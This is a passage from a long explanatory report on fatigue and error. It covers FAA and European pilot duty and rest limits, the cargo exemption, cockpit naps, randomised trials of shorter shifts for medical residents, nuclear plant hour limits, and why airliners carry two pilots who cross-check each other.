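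A pilot who has crossed many time zones keeps the duty limits for the last place her body clock had adjusted to, minus 30 minutes. Otherwise, an airline could schedule her for a long duty when it was morning locally but the middle of the night for her.

### Rest, fitness and exceptions

Before each duty, a pilot must have at least 10 consecutive hours of rest, including the opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. If she finds she won't get those 8 hours, she must tell the airline and cannot report for duty until she has had a full rest period.

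The same minimum rest applies before both duties in the example, but it is more useful before the 7 a.m. start because the pilot can sleep at night. Before the 11 p.m. start, the minimum rest runs from 1 p.m. to 11 p.m., when most people find it hard to sleep for long. The FAA was not convinced that a longer rest would help much, since the extra time would also fall during the day, so it relied on shorter night duties instead.

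Tiredness also builds up from one duty to the next. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* lists four limits:

| Period | Flight duty | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 168 hours (7 days) | 60 hours | no limit |
| 672 hours (28 days) | 190 hours | 100 hours |
| 365 days | no limit | 1,000 hours |

A pilot working 14-hour duties would reach the weekly limit during her fifth duty. She must also have 30 consecutive hours free in every 168-hour period. Pilots may work at most three nights in a row if their duties overlap the hours from 2 to 6 a.m., or five if they have at least two hours each night to sleep in suitable accommodation on the ground. The FAA based these limits on modelling that predicted much worse performance after the third night.

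These limits have been stable. According to the June 2026 eCFR text, the weekly, monthly and yearly limits were last amended in November 2013. The duty table from June 2026 matches the CustomsMobile copy from December 2025.

A pilot can comply with every limit and still be exhausted, perhaps because a sick child kept her awake. Each pilot must therefore declare before every flight that she is fit for duty, and an airline may not let her start or continue if she reports being too tired. The FAA also proposed that airlines assess their pilots for fatigue, but dropped the idea because no objective test existed.

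The declaration is a weak safeguard because tiredness impairs judgement, including pilots' judgement of how tired they are. Boeing and a pilots' union raised this objection, and the FAA answered that annual training would help pilots recognise fatigue. The FAA also refused to prohibit retaliation against pilots who report fatigue. Airlines may investigate why a pilot was tired and take action if they think it was the pilot's fault, which gives pilots a reason not to report fatigue. In a survey of pilots at large operators in Alaska, 22 percent said that at least once a month they decided to fly while fatigued.

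An airline can exceed any of the limits if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that is at least as safe as those limits. The airline has to train staff, collect reports of fatigue, monitor its crews and review how well the system works. To justify a longer duty on a particular route, it can first obtain a temporary exemption and measure how tired the pilots become. This approach makes sense for a route that the standard table doesn't suit, but it depends heavily on how well the regulator checks the airline's evidence. The NTSB wanted such systems to supplement fixed limits rather than replace them.

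### Extra pilots and in-flight rest

Long flights carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest. Two are normally at the controls. The rules allow a longer duty if the crew has more pilots and a better place to sleep. These are the limits for the two start times in the example:

| Crew and rest facility | Report at 7 a.m. | Report at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Three pilots, reclining seat | 15 hours | 13 hours |
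| Three pilots, separate bunk | 17 hours | 15 hours |
| Four pilots, reclining seat | 15.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Four pilots, separate bunk | 19 hours | 17 hours |

The FAA based the credit for rest on a report by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. TNO recommended extending the duty by 75 percent of the rest period if the pilot has a bunk, 56 percent if she has a seat in the cabin that lies flat or nearly flat, and 25 percent if the seat only reclines. Four hours in a bunk would justify three more hours of duty, while four hours in a reclining seat would justify only one.

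Flight time may not exceed 13 hours with three pilots or 17 hours with four. At either limit, each pilot spends about eight and a half hours at the controls if the crew shares the two seats equally. The pilot who will land the aircraft must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty, and the pilot who will monitor the landing must have 90 consecutive minutes at some point.

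The sleep researchers Belenky and Graeber argued that the limits for these crews should not depend on departure time. They cited unpublished modelling in which pilots who rested in the second half of a long flight were about equally alert regardless of when they had left. The final rule kept the variation by departure time, but a late start shortens the limit much less for a crew with a bunk than for two pilots alone. Starting at 11 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. reduces the maximum duty by two hours for four pilots with a bunk, and by four hours for two pilots making two flights.

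### How the European limits compare

The European Union's flight time rules, which took effect in 2016, are stricter than the American ones by day and more permissive at night. Two pilots flying two flights may be on duty for up to 13 hours if they start at 7 a.m. and up to 11 hours if they start at 11 p.m., but the airline must manage the fatigue risk of night duties longer than 10 hours. Before each duty, a pilot must rest for at least as long as her previous duty lasted, with a minimum of 12 hours if the new duty starts at her home base and 10 hours if it starts elsewhere.

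Europe sets no daily limit on flight time. Its earlier rules had none either, and when airlines asked the FAA to drop its own daily limit, the agency replied that Europe compensated with shorter maximum duties, longer rests and lower limits on flight time over longer periods. Europe's 2016 rules still allow only 900 hours of flying in a calendar year.

The regulators drew on much the same sleep research but set different limits. It supports shorter duty at night, but it can't determine whether the limit should be 10 hours or 11. That also depends on the other limits and on how much risk and cost a regulator will accept.

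### Why cargo airlines are exempt

The FAA originally proposed the same limits for passenger and cargo airlines. Cargo airlines objected that a cargo crash would mostly destroy property, while a passenger crash could kill hundreds of people. They also said their business depended on night flights and schedules set by customers. Many of them already gave pilots somewhere to sleep while workers sorted the freight, and their pilots flew fewer hours in total than passenger pilots.

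Pilots' unions and the NTSB wanted a single standard because fatigue affects pilots in the same way whatever the aircraft is carrying. The FAA used the same argument against charter airlines that asked to keep 16-hour duties for passenger flights, replying that a different business model would not make their pilots any less tired.

The FAA exempted cargo airlines because of cost. It estimated that applying the rule to them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo accident would be worth between $20 million and $33 million, depending on the number of crew members on board. The rule would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 accidents to pay for itself. For passenger airlines, the estimated cost was $390 million and the benefits were between $376 million and $716 million. Because the lower estimate fell short of the cost, the FAA also had to rely on benefits it could not quantify.

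The calculation explains the exemption, but it isn't evidence that cargo pilots can safely work longer. It also puts a low value on preventing an accident because few people are on board, although a freighter that crashed into a town could kill many more. Cargo airlines can choose to follow Part 117, but not flight by flight. Those that don't may use the older rules, which allow non-scheduled and cargo operators to plan duties of 16 hours for crews without extra pilots, and 30 hours for larger crews, at any time of day. The FAA considered duties of that length almost always unsafe for passenger flights.

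### Naps at the controls

A pilot who becomes unexpectedly sleepy on a two-pilot flight has no bunk and no relief pilot. Some airlines outside the United States let her take controlled rest, a short, agreed nap in her seat while the other pilot flies.

The best-known evidence comes from a NASA experiment that Rosekind and colleagues published in 1994. The 21 pilots in the study flew scheduled flights across the Pacific in crews of three. Twelve had a planned 40-minute rest period in their seat during the cruise, taking turns so that two people were always on duty. The other nine worked as usual. The pilots who were given rest periods fell asleep in 93 percent of them, usually within about six minutes, and slept for an average of 26 minutes. Later in the flight, they did better than the other nine on a reaction-time test, and recordings of their brain activity and eye movements showed fewer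 brief episodes of sleepiness.

The pilots who napped also had 40 minutes away from their duties, so part of the benefit might have come from the break. A third group that rested without sleeping would have helped separate the two effects. But the improvement lasted until the descent, and the benefit of a break seems to fade within about half an hour of returning to work, so sleep is the more likely explanation. The experiment was also small, and the pilots knew whether they had been allowed to nap.

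Boeing and the Aerospace Medical Association supported controlled naps when the FAA was writing its rule, though the association did not want airlines to use them to justify longer duty periods. The FAA left them out because it had too little evidence that a pilot could nap safely on a flight without extra crew. NASA's results do not settle that question, because the cockpits in its study held three people, so two stayed awake while one napped. A modern two-pilot cockpit would have only one person awake during a nap.

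European guidance allows one pilot to sleep briefly during a flight, known as controlled rest, in response to unexpected fatigue. The pilot can rest for up to about 45 minutes, a limit meant to prevent deep sleep, and then has another 20 minutes to wake up fully before resuming duties. The other pilot has to monitor the flight alone, and nobody in the cockpit would notice if he fell asleep too, so airlines usually have the cabin crew check on him.

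### Do these rules counter the vigilance decrement?

The claim that these rules address vigilance decrement probably comes partly from the word "vigilance". *The two-process model of sleep regulation revisited* (2004) says the model explains changes in "daytime vigilance", but there the phrase means the slow rise and fall of alertness over a day. The equations don't represent what a person does while awake, so in the model an hour spent watching an autopilot raises sleep pressure as much as an hour spent in a café.

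The FAA lists time on task among the causes of fatigue and describes it as working continuously without a break. But when it explains the limits, it uses "time on task" to mean the total hours a pilot spends flying. Part 117 does not limit unbroken monitoring, so two pilots who report between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. may legally watch the instruments throughout a single nine-hour flight.

The daily limit on flight time comes closest to addressing the work itself. Airlines called it redundant because the duty limit already restricts how long a pilot can fly. The FAA replied that, under a duty limit alone, flying for five hours and waiting in an airport for four counts the same as flying for eight and waiting for one. It argued that flying requires constant alertness and is more tiring than waiting. That is a good reason to count flying separately, but it concerns tiredness over a whole day.

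The limit comes too late to affect a decline that happens in the first half-hour. For the observer in the earlier example, cutting nine hours of unbroken watching to eight would raise the average hit rate only from 70.4 to 70.5 percent. The shorter watch could still be worthwhile if she is very tired by the ninth hour.

The duty table does nothing to discourage long, quiet periods of monitoring. It allows a longer duty for one long flight than for six short ones, even though the long flight may include hours of level cruise, while the short flights have frequent takeoffs and landings to interrupt the pilot's monitoring. This is reasonable if the concern is the workload of takeoffs and landings, but a rule based on Mackworth's results would give more weight to the cruise.

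Rest periods and night limits can still improve monitoring. A pilot who has slept well should detect more from the start of her watch, and she is less likely to fall asleep during it. Extra pilots provide real breaks from watching, because another pilot takes her seat. But the rules set a minimum length for this rest without limiting the time at the controls before it, so a pilot could watch for several hours before her break.

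Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would require four pilots for the two seats on every flight, including short ones. Airlines are unlikely to pay for that. On an ordinary flight, both pilots stay at the controls for hours and rely mainly on each other to catch anything one of them misses.

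## Do limits on working hours reduce errors?

Limits on duty hours are based on the assumption that people make more serious mistakes late in a long working day. Sleep research suggests this is likely, but it doesn't settle whether a limit prevents errors, because someone else has to do the tired person's remaining work. That colleague may be overloaded and has to take over a job halfway through. Hospitals have tested shorter shifts in large randomised trials, with conflicting results. Aviation researchers have had to look for patterns in accident records instead.

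### Accidents late in a pilot's duty

*Are pilots at risk of accidents due to fatigue?* (Goode, 2003) compared the hours at which accidents happened with the hours pilots normally work. Goode, an economist at the FAA, found 55 accidents on US airlines between 1978 and 1999 that involved human factors and for which he had a record of the pilots' previous 72 hours. For the normal pattern, he used one month of captains' duties at ten airlines in 1999, about 1.24 million hours.

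| Hour of the duty period | Share of duty hours | Accidents | Share of accidents | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 15 | 27% | 0.79 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 15 | 27% | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 14 | 25% | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 8 | 15% | 1.65 |
| 13 or later | 1% | 3 | 5% | 5.62 |

If time on duty made no difference, every ratio would be close to 1. Goode concluded that the risk rises with hours on duty and that a limit would reduce it. His statistical test gave a highly significant result, but about three-quarters of the test statistic comes from the three accidents in the bottom row, where about half an accident would be expected by chance. The test is unreliable with numbers that small. If the last two rows are merged, the result just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. A direct comparison of the first nine hours with the later ones still meets that threshold,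 so the risk probably does rise, but the figure of 5.62 could easily be far too high.

The data may also exaggerate the risk of late hours. Nine of the ten airlines supplied scheduled hours rather than hours worked. Delays stretch some duties from 11 hours to 13, so Goode probably counted too few uneventful hours in the bottom row. Airline accidents also happen mostly around takeoff and landing, according to the National Research Council's *The Effects of Commuting on Pilot Fatigue* (2011). A duty period starts with preparation on the ground and usually ends soon after a landing, so its last hours would look more dangerous even if pilots never got tired.

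Of the 55 accidents Goode studied over 22 years, 44 happened before the tenth hour of duty. If the later hours had been as safe as the earlier ones, they would have had about 5 accidents instead of 11, so removing all the extra risk would have prevented about 6. Goode also found no hour at which the risk jumped, so a regulator can't use his figures to choose between a limit of 10 hours and one of 14.

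### Why accidents are a poor test of the 2014 rule

Goode's 11 late accidents amount to one every two years, or two or three in the five years before a new rule. If the rule prevented them all, the next five years would have none, but that would also happen by chance about 8 percent of the time even if the rule had no effect. If the rule only halved their number, a clear effect would take several decades to appear.

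Anyone comparing accidents before and after the US rest rule took effect in 2014 would have to allow for other changes. For example, the law that prompted the rule also raised the flying experience required of new first officers at about the same time. Cargo airlines are exempt from the rest rule and could serve as a comparison group, but they operate far fewer flights.

Pilots' sleep and reaction times would be a more sensitive test because researchers can measure them on every duty, whether or not anything goes wrong. Longer sleep would show that the rule had worked as the FAA intended, but not how many accidents the extra sleep prevented. Surveys also provide more data than accidents. *Duty hours and incidents in flight among commercial airline pilots* (2016) used questionnaires from 954 European pilots to test a model of how long hours contribute to incidents. But a pilot who feels exhausted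 may also remember more incidents.

### A trial that added a doctor

Serious errors are much more common in intensive care than in airline flying, so researchers can count them directly in hospital trials. The doctors in these trials were residents, who train in a specialty while treating patients. In the US, first-year residents are called interns, and residents have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more.

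*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) tested a shorter schedule in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight and could work up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns split the long shift into a day part and a night part, and could work about 16 hours in a row at most. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, and the researchers chose at random which schedule the intern worked in which unit.

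Doctors followed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours and recorded possible serious errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. Two other doctors then judged each incident without knowing which schedule the intern had worked. Over 2,203 patient-days, interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one.

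The traditional schedule produced 36 percent more serious errors, so the new one produced 26 percent fewer. Two later accounts misreport this result. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates* gives the reduction as 36 percent. A review, *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, reports a 5.6-fold increase in medical errors on the long shifts, but that figure covers only diagnostic errors, of which interns made about 24 on the traditional schedule and 3 on the new one.

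More sleep is a plausible reason for the improvement. A companion paper, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (2004), reports that interns on the new schedule worked 65 hours a week instead of 85 and slept nearly six hours a week more. Their rate of attentional failures during night work fell by more than half. The researchers measured signs of sleepiness, so this is evidence about fatigue. It doesn't show whether interns also had a vigilance decrement, meaning that they noticed less as a shift went on.

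The new schedule added staff and a supervised handover as well as shortening shifts. The fourth intern replaced the hours that the others gave up, so the units had about 262 hours of interns' work a week, compared with 255 before. Shifts also overlapped by an hour each evening so that the departing intern could explain the patients' condition to the arriving one under a senior doctor's supervision. The result, which came from a single hospital, therefore supports shorter shifts together with extra staff and a careful handover.

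The trial also could not show whether fewer patients were harmed. Preventable injuries did not differ significantly between the schedules, but the trial had only an 11 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference.

### Two trials that counted deaths

In 2011, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets the rules for US residency programmes, limited interns to 16-hour shifts. Two later trials randomly assigned training programmes, rather than individual doctors, either to follow that limit or to be exempt from it.

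The FIRST trial, published in 2016, covered 117 general surgery programmes in the academic year 2014–2015. Some kept the standard limits, while others could ignore the rules on shift length and time off between shifts. Deaths and serious complications within 30 days of surgery did not differ between the two groups. In 2017, ACGME allowed interns to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours again.

The second trial, iCOMPARE, was similar but took place in internal medicine. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*, 32 programmes had flexible hours and 31 kept the standard limits. The researchers examined 264,585 hospital admissions of older patients and compared deaths within 30 days in the trial year, 2015–2016, with those in the year before. The death rate went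 from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard ones.

iCOMPARE was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 1 percentage point. The result ruled out a disadvantage for flexible hours larger than 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly passed. A disadvantage of 0.9 points would mean 9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which most people would consider a serious harm. The trial therefore doesn't show that long shifts are as safe as short ones, and the death rate fell slightly more in the programmes that kept the limits.

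Deaths are also a coarse measure of tired doctors' mistakes. Suppose that residents' errors contribute to one in twenty of these deaths, and that shorter shifts prevent a quarter of those errors. The death rate would fall from 12.5 percent to about 12.3 percent, much too small a change for iCOMPARE to detect reliably. Senior doctors, nurses and pharmacists also catch many mistakes before they reach a patient. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues instead that researchers should separate errors without consequences from actual harm. That is fair, since patients care about harm, but because most errors cause none, a trial can fail to find a difference in harm even if shorter shifts reduce errors.

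The interns in iCOMPARE also slept for nearly the same time under both sets of rules, averaging 6.85 hours a day in flexible programmes and 7.03 in standard ones (Physician's Weekly, 2019). Both groups still had to work no more than 80 hours a week on average. If long shifts cause errors through lost sleep, a difference of 11 minutes a day is unlikely to have had much effect on patients.

### More sleep but more errors

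The ROSTERS trial (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*) again measured errors, this time in six paediatric intensive care units across the United States. Each unit scheduled its resident physicians for shifts of 24 hours or more for eight months and shifts of at most 16 hours for another eight, in random order. Observers spent 72,102 hours following residents, and the trial covered 38,821 patient-days, nearly 18 times as many as the 2004 trial.

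The shorter shifts reduced fatigue as planned. Residents slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1, and they got less than four hours' sleep on 9 percent of days instead of 25 percent. They also did better on tests of mental performance. Yet they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79.0 on the long ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals and between the two periods of the trial, the error rate was 53 percent higher on the shorter shifts.

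Errors rose at three units, by factors of 1.5 to 5.9, did not change significantly at two, and fell by about three-quarters at the remaining one. Because the effect varied so much between hospitals, it probably depends on how each hospital covered the work.

The average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8 in these hospitals, whereas the Boston hospital in the earlier trial kept the workload constant. The three units where errors increased had started with the most patients per resident, and the one unit where they fell had started with the fewest. Czeisler, one of the researchers, told Brigham and Women's Hospital that one unit had four or five patients per resident before the change and another had ten. He said that adding a quarter more patients to the second unit could push it to breaking point.

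Heavier workload is the best explanation for the extra errors, but the trial does not prove it. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter shifts appeared to reduce errors by 46 percent. When they grouped the same workloads into four categories, the reduction was 26 percent, and with three categories, errors appeared to increase by 32 percent. The results probably varied this much because they had only one average workload for each unit on each schedule, 12 values in all. Hospitals with heavy workloads may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely senior doctors supervised residents.

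### Handovers between shifts

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. A doctor who has spent all day with a child knows how the child looked that morning and which treatments have already failed. She would still know this if she stayed overnight, though she would be tired. When she hands over instead, she has to tell a colleague who may never have seen the child, and anything she forgets to mention can lead to an error, even if the colleague is fully rested.

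In ROSTERS, residents on the shorter schedule handed over more patients each evening at all six units, but errors increased at only three. The shorter schedule in the 2004 trial also led to more handovers, yet residents made fewer errors. More handovers therefore don't make shorter shifts harmful by themselves, but they could have added to the errors at units that managed them badly. Landrigan and colleagues found no obvious difference between the units' handover procedures that would explain their results, though a written procedure doesn't show how thoroughly tired doctors follow it at the end of a shift.

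The differences in sleep, staffing and outcome make the four trials less contradictory than they first appear:

| Trial | Extra sleep with shorter shifts | Patients per doctor | Result with shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns, 2004 | 50 minutes a day | kept constant by adding an intern | 26% fewer serious errors |
| FIRST, 2016 | no figure | not recorded | no difference in deaths or serious complications |
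| iCOMPARE, 2019 | 11 minutes a day | no figure | no clear difference in deaths |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | 33 minutes a day | rose from 6.7 to 8.8 | 53% more serious errors |

### Evidence from studies without randomisation

*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only 8 of them randomised. Across the studies of deaths within 30 days, shorter shifts were associated with 11 percent lower odds of death, and limits of 16 hours or less with 16 percent lower odds. The two randomised trials in that comparison showed no significant effect.

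Many of the other studies compared patients before and after a change in the rules, and treatments may also have improved over that time. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that lasted more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared. This suggests that better medicine, rather than shorter shifts, explains much of the apparent fall in deaths. They also found no significant effect on complications or other injuries.

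Studies based on doctors' own reports are more favourable to limits. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes an eight-year study of more than 4,800 senior residents, who reported more errors and preventable injuries to patients when they worked over 48 hours a week. The risk doubled above 60 hours. But in busy weeks residents treat more patients as well as sleeping less, and each extra patient is another chance to make a mistake. The study suggests that long hours are dangerous, but it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital cut hours and had fewer doctors to treat the same patients.

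### Limits at nuclear power plants

Serious nuclear accidents are far rarer than airline crashes, so counting accidents could not show whether hour limits at nuclear plants work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless sets limits in Subpart I of Part 26 of its regulations. The limits apply to people whose mistakes could directly affect safety or security, including control-room operators, workers who maintain important safety equipment, some emergency staff and armed guards.

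The rules limit how long these people may work in a day, over two days and in a week, and require breaks between shifts and regular time off. A plant can waive the limits if it needs someone to stay for safety or security reasons, but a supervisor must first assess whether that person is fit to continue. Plants must also assess workers for fatigue in some other cases, such as when someone reports being too tired to work safely.

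Plants may exclude handover time when they calculate working hours. This exception is sensible because it lets an operator near her limit explain an unusual reading to the next shift without breaking the rule.

Records of working hours and waivers can show whether a plant complies with the limits, but not whether its operators make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving operators the same simulated faults before and after a change in their hours. Without such tests, the case for the limits rests largely on general research into fatigue.

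### What a limit needs in order to help

An hour limit can prevent errors only if people sleep more as a result. An employer could satisfy a limit on shift length by scheduling more shifts, or by moving shifts so that people have to sleep at times of day when they sleep badly. The 11-minute difference in sleep in iCOMPARE shows how little a limit may change. Sleep is therefore worth measuring before looking for an effect on accidents or deaths.

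The employer also needs enough staff to cover the hours the limit removes. When the interns' week fell from 85 to 65 hours in the Boston trial, the hospital needed about 30 percent more interns, so adding a fourth to a team of three was enough. In ROSTERS, the average week fell from 68.4 to 61.9 hours, so the hospitals would have needed about 10 percent more residents to cover the same hours, plus some time for the additional handovers.

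Limits on working hours are less likely to increase workloads at airlines than at hospitals. If a crew runs out of hours, the airline has to find another crew or delay the flight, because pilots can't fly two aircraft at once. A hospital's patients still need care when a resident goes home, and her colleagues can take them on without anyone deciding that the extra load is safe. A hospital that shortens shifts should therefore also limit the number of patients per doctor and hire enough doctors to keep to that limit.

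## Why do large aircraft need two pilots?

US law requires a second pilot on airliners mainly so that two people can share the work and one can take over if the other collapses. The second pilot may also notice mistakes that limits on working hours can't prevent, such as a well-rested colleague selecting the wrong altitude. To the legal requirement, airlines have added a system of mutual checks, which catches some errors much better than others.

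### The legal basis

US rules set crew size in two stages. First, the manufacturer must show how many people the aircraft needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014), section 25.1523, requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given each member's workload, how easily each can reach the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* lists the tasks that count toward the crew's workload: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that affect the workload, including the incapacitation of a crew member, which the FAA considers whenever the operating rules require at least two pilots. A manufacturer seeking approval for a crew of two therefore has to consider whether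 either pilot could cope alone, and in this respect the law treats the second pilot as a backup.

The second stage depends on who operates the aircraft. For airlines, section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least two pilots, a pilot in command and a second in command. An airline would need both even if the manufacturer had shown that one pilot could do all the work.

Section 91.531 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers other operators, such as a company that flies its own staff. It requires a second in command on large aeroplanes (above 12,500 pounds, or 5,670 kg), but exempts any aeroplane certified for one pilot, as some business jets are. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, a paper on the prospects for airliners with one pilot, a British aircraft above 5,700 kg must have at least two pilots when it carries the public.

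### From three crew members to two

Older jet airliners had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who ran the engines and other systems from a separate panel. As manufacturers automated this work, they began to design cockpits for two. Some US airlines had flown jets with two-person crews since the mid-1960s, but the dispute over crew size intensified in August 1980, when the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, objected. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported.

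McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), who had 120 days to complete the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development. They based these conclusions on workload, the accident record and the risk of incapacitation.

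Douglas had assessed workload by listing the crew's tasks and comparing the time they took with the time available. Its pilots and the FAA's then flew the aircraft on typical airline routes for several days, with simulated equipment failures and a simulated incapacitation. ALPA objected that these methods did not measure mental effort. McLucas and colleagues agreed that the methods had shortcomings but found no accepted alternative. They wrote that a workload assessment for certification basically determines whether the crew has time for all its tasks without unacceptable stress. A crew in quiet cruise passes that test easily because it has so little to do, but the test doesn't show whether anyone is still paying attention.

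The task force examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
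| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which were unrelated to crew size. Crew-related rates were lower for two-person crews per departure but lower for three-person crews per hour, a discrepancy that arose because aircraft with three-person crews made longer flights. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures, since most accidents happen near airports.

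They called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable, then said that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The data are too weak to support the second claim. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews.

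The unions argued that if a pilot collapsed on the controls, a third crew member could restrain them and help to land. Manufacturers and airlines replied that in a cockpit built for two, the remaining pilot can reach everything, whereas if a flight engineer is incapacitated, neither pilot can operate the engineer's panel from the front seats. The task force found 84 cases of incapacitation on US airlines between 1962 and 1980, none of which led to a fatal accident. It concluded that training mattered more than the number of crew.

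Vigilance had little influence on the task force's decision, and the vigilance decrement was not among its reasons. The unions argued that a third person would catch more errors, and some evidence supported them. In near-collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally watchful. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. McLucas and colleagues gave these findings little weight because the reports were voluntary and the accident record showed no matching difference.

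They also cited a study of landing accidents in which the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation on only 2 of 12 flights. But a sample of accidents leaves out every flight on which a flight engineer's warning prevented one, so it understates how useful the third crew member was.

The manufacturers and airlines cited inattention as a reason for the smaller crew. They said that so much automation would leave a third person with too little to do, and that this person would become bored and complacent and distract the others with conversation. The task force called the evidence on how well crews of different sizes monitor one another inconclusive. The same argument could also be made against the second pilot once automation had taken over enough of the remaining work.

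### How the two pilots check each other

The pilot flying usually works through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring handles the radio as well as the checking. Suppose the aircraft is cruising at 34,000 feet on autopilot and a controller clears it to descend to 24,000. Details vary between airlines, but the crew would typically do the following:

1. The pilot monitoring reads the clearance back to the controller, who listens for mistakes.
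2. The pilot flying turns a knob until the autopilot's altitude window shows 24,000, points to the window and says the number aloud.
3. The pilot monitoring compares the window with the clearance he heard and confirms it aloud.
4. The pilot flying selects a descent mode and reads aloud the mode that appears on the instrument display. The pilot monitoring checks it too. Pressing a button doesn't guarantee that the autopilot has accepted the command.
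5. The pilot monitoring watches the descent and calls "one thousand to go" at 25,000 feet. The pilot flying checks that the autopilot is about to level off.
6. Both check that the aircraft levels off at 24,000 feet. If it doesn't, the pilot monitoring says so and the pilot flying corrects it.

These steps catch different errors. If the pilot flying sets 21,000 by mistake, the other pilot should see it in step 3. If the number is right but the autopilot stays in its old mode, step 4 should reveal it. If both pilots misheard the clearance as 21,000, the cockpit checks will pass because both are comparing the window with the same wrong number, and only the controller can catch the mistake. A second check is worth much less when both people are likely to make the same error.

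Most airlines use challenge and response for checklists. The pilots first set the switches from memory in a fixed order. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other looks at the switch or instrument and answers with its actual setting. The pilots therefore go over every item twice. If they skip the first stage and set each switch as they read the list, they are using the checklist as instructions, and nobody checks the result.

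An article published by the Flight Safety Foundation reports that NASA's eye-tracking studies found pilots sometimes look at an instrument without noticing what it shows, or see what they expect to see. The article also describes any checklist with two or more items as open to interruption, and a pilot who stops halfway has to remember where to resume.

The pilot monitoring also has a duty to speak up, even if the pilot flying is the captain. At some airlines, if a pilot does not respond properly to two spoken challenges, the other must take control. McLucas and colleagues described this rule as a safeguard against subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot still sits upright and seems normal but is no longer flying the aircraft.

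### How often the checks fail

Investigators study flights that went wrong, so few people see what crews do on uneventful ones. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman sat in the cockpit's spare seat and recorded every time the crew didn't follow the written procedures exactly. He and Dismukes called these "deviations" rather than errors because a few were sensible responses to the situation.

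| Type of deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight, with wide variation. Each flight offers many opportunities for error. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews probably went wrong on well under 1 percent of these opportunities.

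More than half of the monitoring deviations were late or missing callouts, and 140 of those, more than two per flight, were the "one thousand to go" call from step 5 above. Usually nothing happened, because the autopilot levelled off anyway. A missing call matters when someone has set the autopilot incorrectly, because the crew then loses one of its last chances to notice. More seriously, crews missed required callouts on 11 unstable approaches, in which the aircraft was not settled at the right speed and on the right path for landing. Eight of these approaches were still unstable at the point where the crew should have abandoned the landing.

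The overall figure of 18 percent combines very different kinds of error, so it isn't a general measure of how often a second pilot catches a mistake. When the pilot monitoring forgets a callout, only the pilot flying can notice, and he is busy flying and isn't assigned to check the other pilot's monitoring. It isn't surprising, then, that crews caught only 12 of 211 late or missing callouts and 1 of 113 omitted verifications. They did far better with errors that showed on a display or drew a reply from someone else, catching 14 of 18 wrong settings on the autopilot panel and 25 of 33 lapses in coordination with air traffic control.

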